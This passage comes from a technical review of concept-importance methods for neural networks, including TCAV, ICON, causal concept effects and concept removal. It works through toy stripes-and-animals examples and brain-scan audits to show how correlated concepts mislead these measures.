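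They determined the true importance of each variable from the variance in a layer that changing that variable accounts for. A method's error is half the sum of the differences between its shares and the true ones, so an error of 0.34 means that it gave 34% of the importance to the wrong variables. The seven baselines were a linear probe, the two kinds of concept vector and four measures from regression:

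- Marginal $R^2$ is the variance that a concept explains alone.
- Partial $R^2$ is the variance that is lost when the analyst removes the concept from a regression on all of them.
- Shapley $R^2$ averages a concept's added contribution over every possible order of entering the regression.
- The standardised coefficients are the squared entries of the concept's row in a regression like the one above.

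Each method received the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts. These were the errors at the last three layers:

| Layer | ICON | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal $R^2$) |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial $R^2$) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial $R^2$) |

Marginal $R^2$ had the same fault as the linear probe. It gave irrelevant concepts 8 to 16 times as much importance at a correlation of 0.6 as at 0. For partial $R^2$ and the regression coefficients, false importance did not grow with the correlation, as expected if regression removes the leak. But even at a correlation of 0, these two methods gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did. An irrelevant label still predicts a little by chance, and with 500 images and dozens of labels these small amounts add up.

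More data helped partial $R^2$, but at the last hidden layer it needed about 5,000 images to match ICON, whose error levelled off at about 250 images. When the researchers raised the number of concepts from 5 to 100 while keeping 500 images, ICON's error stayed near 0.20, but the baselines' errors rose to between 0.40 and 0.85. ICON therefore has a substantial advantage for someone with a few hundred labelled images and a long list of concepts. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is less fair to probes and concept vectors, because those methods' scores were never meant to be shares of variance.

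### When the strongest concept takes the shared credit

When two correlated concepts could both explain the same variation, the data can't determine how to divide the credit between them. Rane and colleagues give all of it to the stronger concept, which they describe as a convention suited to screening for shortcuts. This is right if the weaker concept is irrelevant, but if the model uses both, the weaker one gets too little credit.

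In this example, the analyst audits two models at the output, using only the labels for stripes and animals. One model ignores stripes. The other uses stripes half as strongly as animals, so stripes would account for 20% of the output's variance if the concepts were independent. There is no noise, and each concept appears in half of the images. The table shows the share that each rule gives to stripes, after rescaling the stripe and animal shares to add up to 100%.

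| Rule | Stripes ignored, $r=0.5$ | Stripes ignored, $r=0.9$ | Stripes used, $r=0.5$ | Stripes used, $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal $R^2$ | 20% | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| Shapley $R^2$ | 13% | 41% | 34% | 47% |
| Partial $R^2$ | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| ICON's sequential rule | 0% | 0% | 11% | 2% |
| Correct share | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.9, ICON's rule would lead an analyst to dismiss a concept that the model uses. Shapley $R^2$ has the opposite problem, because it divides shared variance evenly and so gives a large share to an irrelevant concept that is correlated with an important one.

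Partial $R^2$ looks ideal here only because the values are rescaled and the data have no noise. Before rescaling, it assigns 2% of the variance in the last case to stripes and 9% to animals, leaving 89% unassigned. A third, uncorrelated concept with a modest effect could then appear more important than either. Partial $R^2$ estimates also become unreliable with noisy data and many concepts, as the simulation showed.

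The sequential rule is least stable when two concepts matter equally. In the sum model, stripes and animals have the same weight, so chance differences in the audit set determine which comes first. That concept gets 75% of the credit at a correlation of 0.5 and 95% at 0.9. A second audit set could reverse the result. ICON's weights $q$ would be nearly equal in this case, so an analyst should report them with the shares to warn readers that the order is unreliable.

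Including the outcome changes the division again. In the running example, the label "zebra" alone predicts 80% of the variance in the sum model's output, slightly more than the 75% that either concept predicts. It therefore comes first, and stripes and animals get 7.5% and 12.5% or the reverse. This is reasonable for an auditor looking for shortcuts, since a model that tracks the correct diagnosis is working as intended. But it is misleading for the question that TCAV was designed to answer, whether the model recognises zebras by their stripes, because the sum model's output depends only on stripes and animals.

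The simulation hardly tested these cases. The concepts that influenced the images were independent of one another, and each correlated pair consisted of one of these concepts and an irrelevant one. The convention is correct for every such pair. The only partial exception was the outcome, which stood in for the unlabelled feature and was correlated with the two concepts that also influenced it. A simulation in which both concepts in a correlated pair influence the image would show how much real importance ICON misses.

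### Variance in a layer and sensitivity of the output

A concept's share of a hidden layer's variance is also a poor guide to whether the output depends on it. In the animal-only model, if the two concepts were independent, stripes would account for half of the layer's variance but none of the output's. In the ToyBrains networks, the 13 concepts that influenced only the image together had 72–84% of the true importance at the second-to-last hidden layer, but 1–2% at the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept's share through several layers instead of interpreting one layer alone.

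Variance also depends on how common a concept is in the audit set. A timestamp in 1% of the images contributes about 25 times less variance than the same timestamp in half of them, even if its effect on each image is the same. A rare shortcut can therefore account for a tiny share of the variance and still determine the prediction whenever it appears. Sensitivity to a clean concept vector does not shrink when a concept is rare, and it has a sign, unlike a share of variance. The two measures are best used together. ICON can identify which of many concepts deserve attention, and vectors from regression or edited images can then estimate the direction and size of their effects.

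Rane and colleagues used only the size of the regression coefficients as a measure of importance. They did not test the coefficients as concept vectors in TCAV, so their results don't show how well such vectors would work there.

### Decomposing one activation into several concepts

The methods so far estimate directions or shares from a whole set of images. A related problem is determining how much of each concept a single activation contains. If a network's concept directions overlap, scoring each concept separately gives the wrong amounts even when the directions are correct. For example, if the direction for stripes is (1, 0) and the direction for animals is (0.6, 0.8), a horse with activation (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 for stripes by dot product, although it has none. Solving for both amounts at once gives 0 for stripes and 1 for animals. Taking the activation's dot products with the weight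 vectors found earlier, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), gives the same result.

Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026), in *SCoCCA*, do this for CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as lists of numbers in a common space. Their method puts the concept directions into the columns of a matrix $D$ and finds the amounts $w$ for an activation $x$ by minimising

$$\tfrac12\,\|Dw-x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

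The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total amount of the concepts, which shortens the description by setting many amounts to exactly zero. For the horse, the solution is 0 for stripes and $1-\lambda$ for animals. The penalty can also remove concepts that are faintly present. With $\lambda=0.2$, a horse with stripes at a tenth of their usual strength is described as having no stripes.

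Joint decomposition can't correct bad directions. With the leaky vectors of the running example, it gives a horse the same false stripe reading, −0.67, as the change of coordinates described earlier. Gordon and colleagues derive their directions using canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of image and caption readings that are as strongly correlated as possible. They multiply the image weights by the covariance of the activations, which turns detection weights into directions along which the activation moves. They name the directions afterward, by matching each one to the class whose average image is most similar.

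This procedure requires the readings for different concepts to be uncorrelated across the images. That assumption is mild in the paper's main experiment, where the concepts are 500 object classes and each photograph has one class label. It is false for stripes and animals in the running example, and the directions would probably mix the two. An analyst with concept labels could instead use the regression directions in the same decomposition, since they do not require uncorrelated concepts.

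## What can be said about a model's reliance on a concept

A cleaner "striped" vector does not settle whether a model relies on stripes. The usual argument goes from a high TCAV score to the conclusion that changing the stripes alone would change the output. It needs four premises:

1. The vector carries stripes and nothing else.
2. The class output rises along the vector.
3. A step along the vector corresponds to changing the stripes in an image.
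4. The resulting change in the output is large enough to matter.

The score is direct evidence only that the output rises. Support for the other premises has to come from elsewhere.

### From a high score to reliance

Entanglement violates the assumption that the vector represents only stripes. The vector (1, 0.5) from the 80 images has a component of 0.5 along the animal direction, and the test against random vectors doesn't detect this. Better evidence that the vector represents only stripes would be getting a similar vector from images that differ only in stripes, or checking that the vector doesn't rank zebras above striped shirts.

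Entanglement does not affect whether the output rises, since the animal-only model's output does rise along (1, 0.5). But whether it rises can depend on the layer. In one of the networks that Nicolson and colleagues trained on Elements, the vectors for "cross" suggested a positive influence on "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Poor vectors are an unlikely explanation, because classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. There was substantial disagreement between layers for 23% of all combinations of concept and class in Elements, and for 14% in a selection of ImageNet classes.

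Results from different layers are likely to differ somewhat. Two vectors in different layers have the same effect only if adding the earlier one always shifts the later activation by the same amount, which is rarely true of non-linear layers.

If the vector leaks, a step along it also changes more than the stripes in an image. For example, a step along (1, 0.5) adds stripes and half an animal. Even with a clean vector, sensitivity can fail to predict the effect of removing a zebra's stripes, because sensitivity describes a tiny step and removing the stripes is a large one. Suppose the output is twice the first number, capped at 1. At a zebra, (1, 1), the sensitivity to stripes is 0, but removing the stripes lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the output is instead $(a_1-0.5)^2$, where $a_1$ is the first number, the sensitivity at a zebra is 1, but the output is 0.25 with or without stripes.

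The size of the effect needs its own measurement. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, compared TCAV scores with the average change in a classifier's output when only the concept changes in the image. Their classifiers distinguished horizontal from vertical bars, bathrooms from showers, and women from men. The concepts were the bar's colour, an object pasted into the room, and blond hair. The researchers varied how common each concept was in the two classes:

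| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Effect of changing the concept | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Colour of a bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Colour of a bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.76 |
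| Blond hair | 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Blond hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The largest possible effect is 1. The effects for hair are estimates because they come from images that a generator edited. Scores between 0.94 and 1.00 correspond to effects from 0.18 to 0.69, so we can infer little about the size of an effect from a high score. Within each set of images, the scores rise with the effect, but a score of about 0.76 corresponds to no effect for colour and a small one for hair.

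### Four claims of increasing strength

An analyst who can't support all four premises may still be able to make a weaker claim. The last column shows whether each claim is true of the animal-only model.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Animal-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes are decodable from the layer | A classifier recognises stripes in balanced, held-out images | True |
| The output is sensitive to a direction that carries stripes | The sensitivity is consistently different from zero | True, along (1, 0.5) |
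| The model relies on stripes, animals or both | The output is sensitive to the plane that contains both directions, or changes when both concepts change in the image | True |
| The model relies on stripes | The output changes when only the stripes change | False |

Sensitivity to a direction shows that a model relies on a group of correlated concepts only if the analyst knows everything the direction carries. If the vectors for "striped" and "animal" also contain grass, the group is stripes, animals and grass. A model that relies on stripes also relies on the group, but a linear classifier may fail to decode stripes if the layer encodes them non-linearly.

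### Sensitivity to a group of concepts

To measure sensitivity to a group, the analyst can ask how much of the gradient lies in the plane spanned by the two concept vectors. Add a third number to the toy layer for grass, so that the leaky vectors are (1, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0). Let $V$ have these vectors as rows, and let $S$ hold the model's sensitivities to them. The length of the part of the gradient in the plane is

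$$G=\sqrt{S^\top(VV^\top)^{-1}S}$$

For five models, this gives:

| The zebra output is | Sensitivity to "striped" | Sensitivity to "animal" | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes plus animals | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| Stripes minus animals | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.41 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$G$ is zero only for the model that uses neither concept. It is 1 for both the stripes model and the animals model, so it can't show which of the two concepts a model uses. But it doesn't depend on the leak, because the two vectors span the same plane whether animals appear in 60% or 90% of the striped images, as long as some images separate the concepts. In a real layer, the gradient will have a small component in any plane, so $G$ needs a baseline from planes spanned by vectors for random images.

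With enough images, regression on the labels could separate the two concepts, but it can't do so reliably in the set of 39 zebras, one striped shirt, one horse and 39 mugs. Assume again that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and take a model that gives stripes and animals a weight of 0.5 each. Regression gives a sensitivity of 0.5 ± 0.25 to each concept. An estimate of 0.5 for both would also be unsurprising for a stripes-only model or for the animal-only model, whose expected values are 0 ± 0.36 for stripes and 1 ± 0.36 for animals.

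The sensitivity to adding both concepts at once is much more certain. It is 1 for all three models, with an error of at most 0.11, so the analyst can conclude that the model relies on at least one of the two concepts. When the images show only zebras and mugs, this combined direction is the only one the data can identify. A combined sensitivity of zero would not show that the model relies on neither concept, because the two effects can cancel, as they do in a model whose output is stripes minus animals.

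### Changing the concept in the image

The most direct test of reliance changes the concept in the input and leaves everything else alone. Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb E\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb E\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $I$ is an image, and $do(C=1)$ means adding the concept to the image rather than selecting images that already have it. Selecting striped images also selects animals, but painting stripes onto a mug doesn't add an animal. In the running example, the effect of stripes is 0 for the animal-only model and 1 for the sum model, however strongly stripes and animals are correlated in the photographs.

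In the researchers' clearest example, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and its predictions stayed the same when the researchers recoloured a bar. The TCAV score for colour was nevertheless 1.0. Orientation leaking into the colour vector would explain this score, because a mean-difference vector for colour computed from such images contains 0.8 times the orientation direction. But the researchers measured changes in the predicted probabilities, which hardly move once a classifier is nearly certain, so they could have missed a small influence of colour on the raw class score.

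Ordinary photographs are harder to edit. Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that takes the class and the concept as separate inputs, then switched only the concept input. The generator learns from the same correlated images, so it may change other things too, and they don't claim it removes all confounding. Their estimates also depended on how they used the generator. In the bars data with shares of 99% and 50%, where the true effect was 0.39, they got 0.44 from newly generated pairs of images but 0.04 from edited versions of real images.

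They suggest two checks on a generator. Changing the class should have a large effect, and changing a randomly assigned label should have almost none. Their generator for coloured digits passed both, with an effect of 0.003 for the random label. But a random label isn't correlated with anything, so this check can't show whether the generator separates concepts that usually occur together.

A model can also rely on a concept whose average effect is zero. If stripes raise the output by 1 on animals and lower it by 1 on other objects, the average effect over equal numbers of both is 0. The analyst should therefore look at the individual changes as well.

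Newer studies often insert simple artifacts because these are easy to add without changing anything else. For example, Rane and colleagues added a lens and a timestamp to skin images. Edited images can also help correct a model. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods and found that the most consistently effective one adds edited images to the training data to break the unwanted correlation.

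### Removing the concept from the activations

When researchers can't edit the input, they can instead remove the concept from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at its task. A common method, iterative null-space projection, trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the activations' component along the classifier's weights, and repeats this until little of the concept is decodable. In amnesic probing, a test built on this method, a drop in accuracy counts as evidence that the model was using the concept.

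Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that removal also takes away correlated features that the model needs. The running example shows how. Suppose the animal-only model reports an animal when its output is above 0.5, and the analyst removes the component along the leaky "striped" vector, (1, 0.5):

| Image | Activation before | Activation after | Output before | Output after |
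|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 |
| Horse | (0, 1) | (−0.4, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Striped shirt | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Mug | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The model now misses all 30 zebras, so its accuracy on the 80 images falls from 100% to 62.5%. Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the model had been using stripes. The removal also made the model depend on stripes, since its outputs for zebras and horses now differ. Removing the clean vector, (1, 0), would have left every output unchanged.

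Kumar and colleagues prove that classifier weights can leak in this way even when the concept's own features separate the examples perfectly. A widest-margin classifier also uses a correlated feature if that feature separates the examples nearest the boundary. The toy probe set doesn't meet this condition, because horses and shirts lie as close to the boundary as zebras and mugs. Real photographs might meet it, for instance if the faintest stripes were all on animals.

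The tests of removal used text classifiers that should not have been using the concept, because every training example had the same value of it. In a synthetic task, the model had to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. Repeated removal reduced accuracy to 50%, the level of guessing, and did so faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, removing the concept of negation words also reduced accuracy to the level of guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

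Stopping early did not solve the problem. When the task label and the concept agreed in 80% of the synthetic examples, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh removal step. By then, changing the sentence length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before any removal.

Given these results, a drop in accuracy after removing a concept is weak evidence that the model relied on it, especially after many removal steps. Removing a single, better-isolated direction can do much less harm, as the timestamp experiment on celebrity faces showed. A lack of change after removal is more informative. If the concept can no longer be decoded and the outputs stay the same, the model probably didn't need it. As with the red triangles, the analyst should compare outputs and not just accuracy.

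Adversarial training, which trains the network so that a classifier can't recover the concept, isn't a reliable alternative. Kumar and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on negation without eliminating it, and produced no significant reduction on the other three datasets. The classifier's accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the training worked, because if the task label and the concept agree in 80% of cases, a classifier can still predict the concept with 80% accuracy from the task features alone.

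### Retraining on balanced data

Retraining tests how much a model's performance depends on a correlation in its training data. Rane and colleagues did this with a network that predicts binge drinking from brain scans. Their data came from middle-aged and older participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, who reported binge drinking either at least weekly or never. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23.

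The network reached an accuracy of 60.0 ± 0.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The share ICON assigned to sex grew from the early layers to the output, where it was larger than that of any other concept. Once ICON had accounted for sex, binge drinking itself explained almost nothing more. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to binge drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction as well.

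The researchers then drew a second sample of about 6,000 people in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and trained the same kind of network with the same settings. Accuracy fell to 53.3 ± 0.5%, so two-thirds of the advantage over guessing disappeared. The ± values cover only the spread between five training runs. Because the test set had about 1,200 people, each accuracy also has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The drop of 6.7 points is more than three times its standard error, but the remaining 3.3 points above chance are less certain.

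A simple calculation supports the conclusion about sex. If the two outcome groups are about the same size and the data include similar numbers of men and women overall, a correlation of 0.23 means that sex alone can predict the outcome with 61.5% accuracy. The original network did no better. Sex also had the largest share in a second type of network, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the data rather than one architecture.

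Retraining produces a new model, however, so it doesn't directly test the original one. Running the original network on the sex-balanced participants would be a direct test. Balancing by sex may also weaken correlations with body size, income and other traits that differ between men and women. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of reliance on sex or something closely tied to it, but weaker evidence about which of these features the network extracts from the scan.

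### Shifted test sets

Researchers can test the original model on data in which the usual correlation no longer holds. Ordinary test sets often contain the same correlation as the training data, as Delzer and Bender point out, so a model can use a shortcut and still have high accuracy on them.

Kumar and colleagues turn this into a measure that they call the spuriousness score:

$$\psi=\left|1-\frac{\text{accuracy on the rare combinations}}{\text{accuracy of a clean model on them}}\right|$$

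Suppose a model is meant to detect animals but uses only stripes. On the 80 images of the running example, it classifies every zebra and mug correctly and every horse and striped shirt incorrectly. Its overall accuracy is 75%, but its accuracy on the rare combinations is 0, so $\psi$ is 1. In the synthetic text task, $\psi$ had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of changing the concept in the text.

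The test needs enough examples of rare combinations. In the set of 39 zebras, one shirt, one horse and 39 mugs, the same model is 97.5% accurate, and only the shirt and the horse show which concept it relies on. Delzer and Bender report that rare groups are often too small even for choosing a model's settings reliably.

### The brain-age audit

Rane and colleagues combined shifted test sets with a conditional independence test to audit a network that predicts a person's age from a brain scan. Researchers hope that the gap between predicted and actual age will reveal accelerated ageing, but the gap isn't a reliable sign of this if the network depends on scanner settings or social differences. The network's average error was 2.89 years.

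ICON attributed about 77% of the prediction's variance to age, and under 1% to a few other concepts combined, such as the date of the scan. The linear probe ranked many other concepts highly. To see which result was more accurate, the researchers took the top five concepts other than age from each method. Two appeared on both lists, which left eight concepts.

The shifted test used two groups of participants with the same age distribution. In the first group, the concept kept its natural correlation with age, and in the second the correlation was close to zero. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the second group.

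The conditional independence test checks whether the prediction and the concept are still related among people who are alike in age and the other seven concepts. The researchers predicted both quantities from those variables, then tested whether the leftover parts were correlated. They had complete data for 3,738 participants and ran the test on five trained versions of the network. Because they were testing eight concepts, they required the largest of the five p-values to be below 0.00625.

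| Concept | ICON share (rank) | Probe score (rank) | Change in error, in years | Conditional test: largest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 (1) | 0.001 | Not feasible | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time in a card game | 0.001 (2) | 0.082 (3) | +0.010 ± 0.022 | < 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 (3) | 0.007 | −0.031 ± 0.016 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 (4) | 0.000 | −0.069 ± 0.029 | 0.48 |
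| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 (5) | 0.072 (5) | +0.038 ± 0.043 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 (4) | +0.024 ± 0.043 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 (2) | −0.002 ± 0.025 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 (1) | Not feasible | 0.15 |

None of the six feasible shifts changed the error significantly. The conditional test found a relation for scan date, reaction time and alcohol use, which are ICON's top three. Neither test supported the three concepts that only the probe ranked highly. This is good evidence that the probe ranked them too highly, but it doesn't show that the network doesn't use them at all. Blood pressure missed the threshold very narrowly, and income missed it by slightly more.

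The shifted test is also less sensitive than the small changes suggest. If using a concept added random errors of about half a year to the predictions, the average error would rise by only about 0.03 years. The researchers also could not apply the test to employment status, the probe's top concept, because none of the youngest participants were retired, so the evidence for that concept comes only from the conditional test.

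A conditional relation doesn't prove reliance either. People with slow reactions for their age may have brains that look older, and the network may respond to those differences. Similarly, an image model that uses only grass could fail the test for stripes if grass is more common around striped animals than around plain ones. About 22% of the prediction's variance had no linear link to age or any listed concept, so the audit can't rule out a shortcut that nobody listed.

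### What a report of concept importance should state

Nicolson and colleagues recommend making concept vectors in several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and remembering that a positive score may come from entanglement. They also recommend checking where in the image a vector applies. To do this in a convolutional network, the analyst can reshape the vector into the layer's grid and compute its length at each position. In their skin-cancer example, the vector for dark borders was strongest along the top edge. Randomly flipping the probe images made the classifiers for artifacts like this more accurate and produced significant scores in more layers.

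Agreement between layers doesn't rule out entanglement, because the same skewed probe set can entangle the concepts in every layer. In the skin-cancer example, many scores for the clinical signs were consistent across layers, even though they came from vectors that Nicolson and colleagues did not trust. For rulers, the scores in two layers pointed in opposite directions, even though the vectors were almost equally accurate.

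These recommendations and the experiments above suggest that a report of concept importance should include:

- how often the listed concepts occur together in the probe set, and which comparison images the analyst used
- how the analyst estimated the vectors, and the scores in every layer tested
- the most similar other concept vectors, together with each concept's similarity to itself
- the average sensitivity or the effect of changing the concept, as well as the TCAV score
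- any test that changed the input, the training data or the test set, and any test that wasn't feasible
- the strongest claim that this evidence supports

For the animal-only model, an analyst with only the leaky vectors could write that "the zebra output is sensitive to stripes, animals or both, and we have not separated them". To write that the model "uses stripes", the analyst would need images that differ only in their stripes.

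### Entangled vectors as a screening tool

Many analysts use concept vectors to decide what to investigate next, and entangled vectors can still be useful for that. Nicolson and colleagues say the problems they found are not a reason to abandon concept vectors. Suppose a model uses one of 40 concepts, and seven others are correlated with it. Screening with entangled vectors might flag all eight, which leaves eight concepts to test instead of 40. If the analyst then tests those eight with edited images, the seven false alarms do little harm.

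False alarms are a bigger problem when each follow-up requires retraining a network or finding hundreds of matched participants. This is the main practical argument for methods that produce fewer of them, such as regression or ICON. Rane and colleagues recommend follow-up tests for ICON's results too, because it only measures correlations and doesn't change the input.

A screen can also miss a concept that the model uses. If animals move the activation twice as far as stripes do and are 50 percentage points rarer among the striped images, the "striped" vector is (1, −1). The sum model's sensitivity to this vector is 0, although stripes raise the output. An analyst who wants to rule out a shortcut, such as a hospital timestamp, should therefore test the shortcut directly even if its score is low.
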